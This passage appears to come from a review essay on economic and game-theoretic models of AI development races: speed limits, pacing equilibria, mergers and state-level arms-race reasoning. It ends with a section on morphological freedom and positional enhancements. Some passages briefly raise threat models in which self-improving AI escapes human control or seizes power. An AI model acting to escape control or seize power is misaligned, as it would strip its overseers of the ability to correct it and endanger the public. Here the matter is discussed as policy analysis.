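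Similarity can also cause the opposite problem, too much waiting, when testing is poor. If the technologies are identical, a rival's release is a free and perfectly reliable test of one's own product. Suppose the chance that they are unsafe is 62 per cent, tests catch 70 per cent of faults, and the first seller keeps 60 per cent of the market. A firm that releases alone loses 0.012 on average, while its rival waits and earns 0.152. Both firms therefore wait and earn a total of 0.064, although an early release by either or both would earn them a total of 0.14.

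That delay is a mistake only if judged by the firms' own profits. Choi and colleagues find that when a catastrophe would greatly harm society, it is best for society if neither firm releases early, unless the later period matters sufficiently more than the earlier one. The public may then benefit from each firm's reluctance to go first. The argument also requires that a firm can end the harm by withdrawing a dangerous product, because watching a rival's release does not help if its failure cannot be undone.

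### Separating the commercial contest from the shared hazard

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* examines how much of AI companies' speed comes from competition for the commercial prize and how much from an externality. Each company's work adds to the hazard, the chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. A disaster would destroy every company's stake, but each company considers only its own loss.

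In the model, three companies pass through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes 5 per cent of its computing power to safety, chooses what share to use for making AI more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. Going slower leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up before the most dangerous stage.

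Consider whether to delay by one more month. Let V be the fall in total hazard over the takeoff period if all N companies delay together. A company that delays alone removes only V/N. It also gets its profits a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate r, and it loses ground in the contest. The last loss is κ(N − 1)π/N, where κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning and π is now the prize's share of the industry's value. The company accepts the delay only if V/N is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying by N gives

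V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

If a common rule binds every competitor at once, no company falls behind the others, and all of V counts. The companies would then jointly accept the delay whenever V ≥ r.

With three companies, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the common rule accepts another month if it cuts total hazard by 0.25 per cent. A racing company requires 8.25 per cent, of which impatience accounts for 0.25, the externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Removing each force from the model gives these results:

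| | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the added risk attributed to the contest depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33 per cent, so the contest accounts for only 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because a company that ignores two-thirds of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every reason for haste, including the contest. Gan averages the two shares to get 65 per cent. If the probability of catastrophe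 at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 per cent and the externality becomes the larger cause.

These results come from an illustrative calibration and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability, then sets the strength of the contest so that they do. The effect attributed to the contest therefore includes any speed that impatience and the externality cannot explain.

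If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no level of competition makes the assumed race an equilibrium. Each month is then so dangerous that moving faster greatly reduces total exposure, and a company does better by either nearly stopping or going as fast as it can. The model also fails to fit if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, because impatience and the externality alone then push companies past the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk from AI at 5 to 10 per cent. Those surveys were not about a full-speed takeoff, which is presumably more dangerous, but they show that the model can fail under reasonable assumptions.

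The benefit of delay also depends on safety knowledge continuing to grow while companies wait. Without that growth, a slower takeoff in this calibration only lengthens the exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down.

### One company's restraint, open publication and the accord

If one of the three companies cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent of computing power, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large relative to what every surviving company keeps, and by speeding up if it is small. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), their university's public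 policy school, a firm that convincingly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down, which can leave all of them better off.

Open publication works much better than lone restraint in Gan's model, at least in an ideal form where every company publishes its capability findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, so they stop racing. Because each company's research moves all of them forward together, each company weighs the full danger against the benefit of arriving sooner, and they all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also leaves out any separate cost of contributing research. With such a cost, each company might wait for the others to pay, as firms do in patent races where the loser can copy the invention for free.

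The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 commits companies to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. If the audits led every company to raise its safety spending from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, the companies would put all the remaining 75 per cent into capability, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4.1 per cent.

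Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If the companies kept their original research shares, a 25 per cent improvement would cut the risk to 63 per cent. But they respond by speeding up, so the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Stafford and colleagues found the same risk compensation, though here it cancels only about a quarter to a third of the benefit. In the model, the accord could still save many lives without slowing any company. Gan does not model how well auditors would detect danger, or what would happen if they could stop a release.

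### Mergers, subsidies and speed limits

The case for mergers is strongest in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where consolidation reduces the share of resources that goes into speed. Gan's results also favour fewer competitors. When the number of companies falls from three to two, the share of computing power each spends on capability drops from 50 to 11 per cent, and the risk drops from 75 to 53 per cent. With four companies, the risk is 81 per cent. But each company's computing power stays the same in this calculation, so it is closer to one company closing than to two merging. Polborn's model supports a merger into a single company but not a merger of three into two.

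Subsidising developers with money or computing power reduces risk below the critical market size and increases it above that size. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that the answer may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. She and her co-authors also see merit in a cautious public project that would compete with private ones. In Choi and colleagues' model, subsidising more accurate tests can make either premature release or excessive waiting more likely, depending on how accurate the tests already are. Choi and colleagues suggest higher liability, smaller first-mover advantages and more varied technology, but doubt that governments can do much about the last two. Where those measures fall short, they favour direct regulation based on risk.

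A speed limit deals with haste most directly, but the regulator usually knows less than the company. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, propose a limit that the regulator can set without the company's private knowledge. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would let the technology grow if it made the decision itself with only what it knows, and sets that as the maximum. It revises the limit as evidence arrives. The company may go slower, and if it does so because it has privately learned of a danger, the public benefits.

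Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule guarantees a better result in the worst case. Under the limit, the public does at least as well as if the regulator had steered the technology itself. A fixed tax on growth doesn't guarantee this, because its effect depends on what the company believes and wants. But their model has only one company. In a race, a company with private bad news might still go as fast as the limit allows, for fear that a rival would pass it. The limit would still cap everyone's speed, but the public would lose some of the benefit of the company's own caution.

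### Does consolidation protect incumbents?

Competition authorities have reason to be suspicious of this argument for mergers, because it suits any dominant company. Gan's model leaves out prices and consumers' gains, so it cannot show whether the extra safety would outweigh what consumers would lose under a monopoly. Choi and colleagues include consumers in their measure of welfare, but in their main model a second firm takes half the market without lowering the price.

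Choi and colleagues show that even a monopolist tends to release its product too early if it pays for too little of the harm. Liability should equal D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm and C is consumers' benefit for every dollar of the firm's profit. If consumers gain $2 for each dollar of profit, the firm should bear a third of the harm because it receives only a third of the benefit. A single fault could also disrupt banks, hospitals and government offices at once if they all rely on one company's AI.

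Merging domestic companies might not calm an international race. *Should there be just one western AGI project* considers how a merger would affect the race between the United States and China. A single project might have a longer lead and better protection against theft, but China might try harder to steal its work. If the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, slowing down at the crucial moment might also be politically harder.

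These objections are weaker against a common speed limit, which leaves every competitor in business. In Gan's calibration, a limit that delays three companies by no more than a year cuts the risk to 47 per cent, slightly below the 53 per cent in a race between two. Such a limit still favours whoever is ahead when it begins, because slowing everyone equally preserves the lead. It also requires rivals to coordinate, which can raise antitrust concerns. Gan therefore distinguishes agreements on safety standards and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. Companies under such a limit could still compete for customers, and could serve them with the computing power they no longer use for capability research.

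## Models and arguments in which rivals hold back

A common speed limit needs somebody to impose it, but rivals might also slow down without one if each expects that speeding up would only make the others speed up too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when two companies that care only about profit would slow down for this reason.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

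In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, the fastest possible pace, and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed rate g, which is less than 1. There is no risk of disaster while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk comes from systems that already exist, so it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

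In the model, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the smaller rate β with its rival's. A firm with a lead earns more for as long as the lead lasts, but no level of capability wins the race outright.

A firm that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level go at full speed below the threshold, where it is safe, and slow to speed g when they reach it. If one firm falls behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to slow down and let it. If the firms are level but already above the threshold, they pause until the threshold reaches them, unless it is so far behind that the harm from waiting would outweigh the benefit.

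Suppose a firm's own racing raises its profit by 20 per cent a year, its rival's racing lowers it by 10 per cent, and the firm discounts future profit at 30 per cent a year. The threshold rises at half the top speed, and the hazard is the same at any distance above it. If both firms pace, they move at half speed, so each gains 10 per cent a year from its own work and loses 5 per cent to its rival's. Profit then grows by 5 per cent a year, and each firm is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05), or 4, times its current yearly profit. If both race, profit grows by 10 per cent a year, but the hazard λ is in effect added to the discount rate, so each firm is worth 1/(0.30 + λ − 0.10) times its current yearly profit.

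| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.00 | 4.35 | Racing only |
| 7.5% a year | 4.00 | 3.64 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% a year | 4.00 | 3.13 | Pacing, but not racing |

The boundaries between these cases are 5 and 10 per cent. When both firms slow to the threshold's pace, each loses 5 points of yearly growth, so pacing together is worthwhile if it avoids a hazard of more than 5 per cent. A firm that slows while its rival races loses 10 points, because its rival does not slow down to offset part of the loss. In general, the boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

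At 3 per cent, a promise to pace for ever would not hold, because either firm can secure at least 4.35 by racing. The firms race even though disaster is eventually certain, because they discount the later profits it would destroy. At 7.5 per cent, both would rather pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race too. At 12 per cent, a firm with a lead would slow to the threshold's pace even if its rival kept racing, since nobody is in danger until the rival catches up. Racing in every situation is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

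The middle case would be a prisoner's dilemma if each firm had to choose its speed once and for all:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4.00, 4.00 | 2.67, 4.44 |
| **A races** | 4.44, 2.67 | 3.64, 3.64 |

The firms can escape the dilemma because each sees what the other does and can respond. A firm that starts racing first never gets the payoff of 4.44, because its rival immediately races too, leaving the first firm with 3.64.

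But the rivals must not start too late. In this example, if both are already above the threshold, they pause only if the threshold will catch up with them within about ten months. Otherwise they race permanently, even though they would have kept pace with the threshold if they had started on it.

### Patience, safety progress and the size of the danger

Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms gain less by going faster than the threshold. If the threshold rose at three-quarters of the top speed, the boundaries in the example would fall to 2.5 and 5 per cent, and a hazard of 7.5 per cent would be enough to rule out the racing strategy. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

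The firms' patience does not affect the boundaries when the hazard is constant. When the hazard grows with distance, a race leads to greater danger later, and patient firms give that danger more weight.

Research that only reduces the hazard above the threshold has the opposite effect from research that raises the threshold. In the example, cutting the hazard from 7.5 to 3 per cent would make lasting restraint impossible. Two firms that could have avoided all risk would then face a 26 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. This is a stronger form of the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues found.

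The firms' common interest also differs from the public's, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that the firms would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to others. Under some conditions, patient firms can earn more than they would by pacing if they cooperate and take turns developing beyond the threshold, which endangers everyone else.

The model also assumes that both firms know exactly where the threshold is and that nothing they do affects safety research. Two real companies could both intend to pace and still disagree about whether they had passed the threshold.

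### Hidden capabilities

Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it, because AI companies use systems internally before releasing them. The capability earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after the lag. A firm that breaks away can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices.

In the example with a hazard of 7.5 per cent, breaking away is worth 4.444 − 0.808e^(−0.225L), where L is the lag in years. Pacing is worth 4, so breaking away becomes more valuable once the lag exceeds about two years and eight months. With a hazard of 5.5 per cent, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, the firms can tolerate a lag of only five months. Above 10 per cent, pacing can survive any lag. But joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag and hazard, because a firm that slows down alone from a level start does not change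 the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by giving access to an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems. In their earlier model, however, faster information can also make matters worse. In their *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can never restart, its rival hears of the stop after a random delay, and each firm fears that the other may be a type that never stops.

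In one of the paper's examples, racing leads to disaster after one unit of time on average, say a year. If each firm were sure that the other was rational, both would always stop eventually, provided that news of one stopping took less than 15 years on average to reach the other. Suppose instead that each gives its rival only an 8 per cent chance of being rational. If news takes more than about 28 months, the firms can still agree to stop at the same moment. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, they cannot. Each would rather keep going until it has seen the other stop, so neither stops and disaster is certain. If news takes less than 7 months, a firm does better by stopping first, since a rational rival will soon follow.

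Such a small amount of trust is enough only because racing is so dangerous in this example. But the reasoning applies more widely. A modest improvement in monitoring may encourage each side to wait for proof before holding back, while a large improvement makes it safe to hold back first.

### When regulation helps and when it harms

These firms look far ahead and calculate. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses an evolutionary model, in which developers copy whatever strategy has earned others the most. A race has a certain number of steps, each of which brings some income, and whoever finishes first gets a prize. Safe developers pay a cost at every step and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers avoid that cost and move at a higher speed s, but with probability p a setback wipes out everything they have earned. They also lose the income from any step in which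 inspectors catch them. Some developers follow a conditional strategy, in which they begin safely and then copy their rival's last move.

When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two safe developers share the prize, and so do two unsafe ones, who finish s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. Joint safety therefore pays better when 1 > s(1 − p), or

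p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe behaviour needs a higher risk than this to spread. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one. A safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If each kind of rival is equally common, the unsafe developer wins three times as much before speed and setbacks come in, so safety spreads only when

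p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between the two thresholds, developers behave unsafely although all would earn more if they were safe, so regulation helps. Above 78 per cent, they become careful without regulation. Below 33 per cent, enforced safety lowers their average earnings. With more than two developers, regulation helps over a wider range, since a single unsafe developer is enough to beat all the careful ones.

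In a long race, regular income matters more than the prize, and the problem can become too much caution rather than too little. In Han and colleagues' main example, two safe developers each earn 1 per step. Two unsafe developers each earn 2 if nobody inspects them, minus any losses from setbacks, so they do better than the safe pair when the risk of a setback is below 50 per cent. Yet safe and conditionally safe developers can take over even when the risk is low enough that developers would earn more if they were all unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage faster innovation in such cases, for instance by monitoring less.

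This advice depends on measuring welfare as the developers' average earnings, which leaves out customers and bystanders. In an extension of the model, setbacks also hurt the other developers in the race, but still nobody outside it. The finding that regulation can do harm is therefore reasonable for a technology whose failures mostly ruin the company responsible, but it is a weak guide to one that could kill people who never bought it.

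Rules are most useful at intermediate levels of risk in both this model and Fudenberg and Koh's, but they serve different purposes. Far-sighted firms that already prefer joint restraint may need only a credible signal to start pacing, while developers who copy last year's winner need a rule that makes unsafe behaviour less profitable.

### Is racing in a state's own interest?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar case about states. They say the argument for racing rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. At first they accept all four and argue that racing would still be far more dangerous than its proponents acknowledge.

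Solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act as their makers intend, would remove only the danger that AGI itself seizes power. A state could still misuse an obedient system, or attack a rival to stop it from building one. Societies could also break down under a series of smaller shocks, or gradually hand over power to AI. AI that could find submarines and missile launchers might make a nuclear first strike look feasible, and a state that feared losing its deterrent would have to take even ambiguous warnings of an attack seriously.

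Racing also makes safety research less useful. Much of it aims to detect when a system has become too dangerous, which gives little help to a government that feels unable to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a racing state might cross the threshold even if it knew exactly where the threshold was.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the leading country would gain a decisive advantage. A country at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, and a large lead would be hard to keep. AI companies cannot yet reliably prevent a well-resourced state from stealing their models, and a desperate rival might sabotage or bomb a data centre. Even if AI systems rapidly improved themselves, the leading country might lose control of them, and then no government would have the advantage.

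In the final version of their payoff table, they also raise the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperating states could share safety research and check each other's compliance. Racing alone now gives 3, joint racing 1 and holding back alone 0, so the game is a stag hunt. If the rival holds back with probability q, holding back is worth 5q on average and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above one-third. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, so one-third is not an estimate, but even in this favourable table a state needs some confidence that its rival will hold back.

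Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that q is not fixed, since a state that races makes its rival more likely to race. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* supports them on this point. It finds that China's public statements and actions do not clearly suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has not consistently acted like a racer either, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. However, public behaviour is limited evidence about programmes that a government would want to hide.

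A state could also try to stop its rival by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed such a system in 2025, called "mutual assured AI malfunction". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the system might gain time but are unsure whether it is wise. Better algorithms will gradually make large, easily targeted data centres less necessary, and if sabotage stopped working, states could enforce the threat only with missiles.

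### Is it a race at all?

Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), go further and reject the description of AI competition as a race. They argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an essay for the national security site Lawfare, that this competition has no finish line like the Moon landing. A country could make a military lead permanent only by conquering its rival, disabling it or threatening it into submission, and few people who talk about winning the race say they mean this.

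They also argue that knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it revealed little about how it had built the model. But the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Rivals can also train their own models on a leader's outputs. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had done this, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too.

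Network effects, the source of a messaging app's first-mover advantage, are weak in AI. A chatbot works just as well for someone whose friends all use a different one, so customers can switch when a cheaper or better model appears. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that companies might still find other ways to keep customers.

If they are right, a country that waits loses less than it fears, because it can catch up later. But competitors can race without a finish line. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model never reach one, yet they still go at full speed when the hazard is low, because even a temporary lead brings in money. Leaks can also undermine restraint, since a careful company may be unable to keep a dangerous discovery from a careless one.

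Some leads last for decades, such as those Arbel and Tokson mention in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, a method of making advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and know-how that nobody can copy from a paper. AI also depends on chips and electricity, so the argument from leaks is stronger for algorithms than for the industry as a whole.

### Decisive advantage, distrust and the cost of being wrong

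Proponents of racing can reply that past leaks are a poor guide to the period that matters most. If AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, a rival that copies a four-month-old model may fall further behind instead of catching up. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to prevent this, but they accept that the strategic advantages of superintelligence could be enormous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that AI coding agents may already show the early stages of such self-improvement.

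This reply is also an objection to the models of restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because each can respond to a rival speeding ahead by doing the same. If a lead of a few months let one side disable the other, that response would come too late.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays on AI drew attention in Washington, added that a "healthy lead" would make the United States safer, since it could use part of the lead to work on alignment and then negotiate from strength. Armstrong and colleagues' model offers some support, because in it a leader that is far ahead takes more care. But the United States would have to gain that lead first, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that China might attack before it did. The paper also argues that a government intent on dominance is unlikely to use its lead for safety.

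Distrust is harder to answer because inspectors cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles and aircraft, and tests of it are imprecise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that agreements would need verification and strong penalties, and that few concrete proposals for enforcement exist. If penalties are necessary, restraint is in a state's interest only after someone has created them.

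Holding back while a rival races could also be far worse than the payoff of 0 in their final table. If it means permanent subjection, and its payoff is therefore set at −10, holding back is better only if the rival is at least 85 per cent likely to do the same. But if joint racing would probably end in human extinction or a nuclear war, its payoff should be −10 too. A state would then be no worse off holding back than racing against a rival that races, so it should hold back if there is any chance that its rival will.

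Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a race would be as bad as a defeat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Such officials would be acting rationally on their own preferences, so a better understanding of the game would not change their minds, though evidence about the size of the risk might.

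### How to tell a dilemma from stable restraint

Outsiders could best tell a one-off prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt if one side slowed down and let the other verify it. In a prisoner's dilemma the other side would try to get ahead, while in a stag hunt it would slow down too. Until that happens, outsiders have to judge from the conditions that make it attractive to race ahead while the other side holds back.

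Investigators can measure some of these, including how long companies use a system internally before releasing it, how soon outside evaluators see it, and how long rivals take to match it. If all these times are short, a company that stops holding back gains little before the others respond. In 2025, the short gap between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 suggested that rivals can catch up quickly. But a single demonstration that a brief lead could disable another country's defences would outweigh many such examples, because that country could not respond afterwards.

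The hazard is much harder to measure, and competitors' beliefs about it predict their behaviour better than the true figure does. In the numerical example, two governments that both put the yearly risk at 3 per cent would race even if it were really 12 per cent. If only one of them believed the risk was 12 per cent, it would want an agreement that the other had no reason to keep.

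## The argument for a right to modify one's body, and how competition bears on it

Supporters of morphological freedom think people have a right to change their own bodies. The idea comes from transhumanism, a movement that hopes to overcome human biological limits through technology. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* traces the term "morphological freedom" to Max More (1993) and Anders Sandberg (2001). Supporters oppose restrictions on such changes on principle, whereas competitors in a race usually oppose a restriction because they would lose something by it. Supporters think a rule could wrong a person it stopped even if it left everybody richer and safer.

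More, a philosopher, originally used "morphological freedom" to mean the ability to alter one's body through technology. Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, redefined it as a moral right in *Morphological Freedom* (Sandberg, 2013), which began as a 2001 talk in Berlin.

### From owning a body to changing it

Sandberg derives the right from more basic ones:

1. People have a right to live and a right to seek happiness.
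2. They disagree about what happiness is and how to reach it, so each needs the freedom to act on their own view.
3. Anyone who controls a person's body can make that person obey, so life and freedom require a right to one's own body.
4. Some people's happiness requires a change to their body, so they have a right to make the change.
5. The choice belongs to the person whose body it is, so nobody may force a change on them either.

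Sandberg applies this right to hair dye, antibiotics and changes of sex, and also to the brain, since freedom of thought would mean little without freedom of brain activity. He links it to More's idea of self-ownership, which lets people change their own bodies without permission and requires others to get their consent before interfering. It is a negative right, which obliges others not to interfere but not to help, so someone may turn their skin green, but no doctor has to help them do it.

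The step from a right to one's body to a right to change it is the most open to doubt. The owner of a historic house can keep strangers out and still need permission to knock it down. The sociologist Steve Fuller rejects proponents' view that morphological freedom is a simple extension of John Locke's theory of self-ownership. The libertarian Robert Nozick thought people should be free to do whatever they want, as long as they leave others equally free. Fuller writes that transhumanists add the freedom to be whoever they want.

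Sandberg answers this in a later chapter, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*. He argues that people change their bodies whenever they learn something, because learning alters the brain, so a person who could not change could hardly be a person. This is a good argument against forbidding all change, but it does not protect every kind of change equally. Sandberg accepts that the limits depend on what justifies the right. If autonomy justifies it, for example, the right does not cover a change that would destroy a person's capacity to choose.

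### The right to refuse

Sandberg thinks the strongest reason to recognise the right may be that it protects people from forced medicine. He imagines a health official who wants to save money by curing disabled people, including those who have built their lives around their disability and do not want a cure. A ban on forced treatment would not be enough, because the official could still denounce anyone who refused as a waste of public money. A right to have a different body would also protect people who refuse from discrimination. Sandberg argues that governments and large organisations have committed the worst abuses of biomedicine, and that their mistakes affect far more people than an individual's do.

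Critics reply that a right to be left alone is too weak. According to Sandberg, Dale Carrico argued in 2006 that real consent requires trustworthy information and support such as health care and a guaranteed income, so that nobody agrees to a change under duress. Sandberg sees this as the familiar dispute between liberals and social democrats about what society owes its members. Competition can also undermine the right to refuse, by putting people who refuse a change at a serious disadvantage even if nobody orders them to accept it.

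### How the right becomes a case for speed

A regulator that keeps a willing adult from a treatment interferes with that adult's body. If the adult has a right to the treatment, the regulator wrongs them unless it has a good enough reason. The burden is therefore on the regulator to prove the treatment dangerous, rather than on the user to prove it safe.

In 2003 More called for resistance to people who impose their own "judgements of safety and effectiveness" on self-experimenters. The political theorist Charles Rubin quotes this in *What is the Good of Transhumanism?* (2008) and reads it as a criticism of the US Food and Drug Administration. Sandberg had made a similar criticism in a mailing-list message, *Re: Morphological Freedom* (2001). When a reader asked what restricted morphological freedom at the time, he replied that laws mostly left such changes to the medical establishment, which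 allowed little beyond curing disease and elective surgery.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion by considering the consequences of delay. In *Human Genetic Enhancements* (Bostrom, 2003), he writes that every day of delay is a day of lost potential, and of torment for people with diseases that genetic technology could have prevented. Anyone who wants a ban or a moratorium therefore has a "heavy burden of proof". Evidence that a technology does more harm than good would defeat this argument. A strict defender of the right would instead want evidence that the technology harms people other than its users, or that users do not understand what they are agreeing to.

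Evidence about safety takes years to collect, so much depends on who bears the burden of proof. A product can be sold during those years if the regulator has to prove it unsafe, but not if the maker has to prove it safe, as with new medicines.

The right covers adults who understand the risks and bear them. Elizabeth Parrish, who ran the biotechnology company BioViva, said that she had received an experimental gene therapy against ageing at a clinic outside the United States. She was well placed to know that nobody could tell her the risks, unlike a customer who trusts an advertisement. The argument for the right entitles that customer to honest information, which somebody has to produce by testing.

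### Sellers, children and bystanders

A seller's own body is not at stake, so a seller can appeal to the right only on behalf of customers. That appeal has some force, because the freedom to buy an implant is useless if nobody may sell one. But it does not protect a seller who hides the dangers. A negative right also does not oblige a government to pay for research, so a government does not wrong anyone by declining to fund a technology, even if this slows its development.

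Sandberg limits his argument to informed, consenting adults. Parents who choose an embryo's genes are not modifying their own bodies, so companies that sell embryo editing have to appeal instead to the freedom to decide what children to have. Nozick imagined a "genetic supermarket" that would meet parents' specifications within certain moral limits. Bostrom, though a transhumanist, thinks the libertarian approach suits reproduction less well than other areas, because the child has the most at stake and cannot consent. Heritable changes raise the same problem in every later generation. Bostrom would outlaw modifications that are too risky or meant to limit the child's opportunities, and would consider subsidies for beneficial ones that some parents could not afford. He also warns against giving the state much power over reproduction, since governments committed the worst crimes of the eugenics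 movement.

Some choices that are good for each child are bad for the population when many parents make them. In *Stocking the Genetic Supermarket*, Gyngell and Douglas discuss a gene variant that protects against malaria but makes people more susceptible to HIV. They imagine a population in which 3 per cent of people get malaria and 5 per cent get HIV. If the two diseases are equally bad, every parent should choose the variant that protects against HIV. But if all do, malaria epidemics could become very severe, and the population might be better off with a mixture. No couple could prevent this harm by choosing differently, because one couple's choice has no noticeable effect on the population.

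Sandberg said in his talk that no social circumstances could justify overruling morphological freedom, which left little room for limits of this kind. His later chapter is more moderate and allows duties to other people to limit the right. That leaves open which effects on others count, including whether making somebody fall behind counts as harm.

### Ten workers and a memory implant

A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on having more of it than others do. Height is partly positional. Gyngell and Douglas report that taller people earn more and are more likely to have a long-term partner, but if every parent chose a taller child, nobody would gain an advantage and everyone would need more food and bigger buildings. The benefits of height are also limited, since greater happiness among women seems to come from the better health and income that go with height, and extreme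 height strains the heart. *The Ethics of Genetic Enhancement* contrasts height with a healthy heart, which is just as valuable when everybody has one.

Suppose ten equally able workers compete for promotion, and over a career each earns an extra $10,000 for every colleague they outrank. Luck decides the order, so each outranks 4.5 colleagues on average and earns $45,000. A memory implant costs $20,000, including the surgery and the side effects. Workers with the implant outrank all those without it, and luck decides the order within each group. One worker's expected earnings, less the cost of any implant, are:

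| | None of the other nine has the implant | All of the other nine have it |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker refuses** | $45,000 | $0 |
| **Worker gets the implant** | $70,000 | $25,000 |

The implant raises a worker's rank by 4.5 places on average, whatever the others do. Each worker therefore expects to gain $45,000 by paying $20,000, so all ten get the implant. The result is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma in which nobody's expected rank changes and each worker is $20,000 worse off.

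The first worker to get the implant takes $5,000 from each of the other nine. A libertarian can reply that nobody has a right to a rank, and that a baker who opens a better shop also takes money from rivals. But the baker's customers get better bread, while this implant only changes the workers' ranking. All ten workers would vote for a rule against it, as hockey players vote for a helmet rule. Sandberg's own premises give the rule some support, because he values freedom partly as a means to happiness, and here unlimited freedom leaves all ten with less of what they want.

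The rule would be harder to justify to a worker who did not care about rank and wanted the implant to remember poems. Sandberg describes Todd Huffman, who had a magnet implanted in a fingertip to find out what it was like to sense electromagnetic fields, and nobody fell behind because he did. The case for the right is strongest for changes like his, made out of curiosity or for self-expression, and weakest for changes that people want mainly because their rivals might get them.

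### When an enhancement is good in itself

Most enhancements would have some absolute benefit, meaning one that does not depend on outdoing anybody. Let b be that benefit, c the cost, v the value of each place in the ranking and n the number of workers. A worker gets the implant if

v(n − 1)/2 + b > c,

but the group gains only if b > c. With a benefit of $5,000, all ten workers still get the implant and each ends up $15,000 worse off. With a benefit of $30,000, each gains $10,000 and a ban would hurt them all. The reply that enhancements have absolute benefits is therefore a good one when those benefits would justify the cost on their own. A stronger immune system might well pass this test. Other people's enhancements can also help those who have none, for instance if a scientist with a better memory finds a cure.

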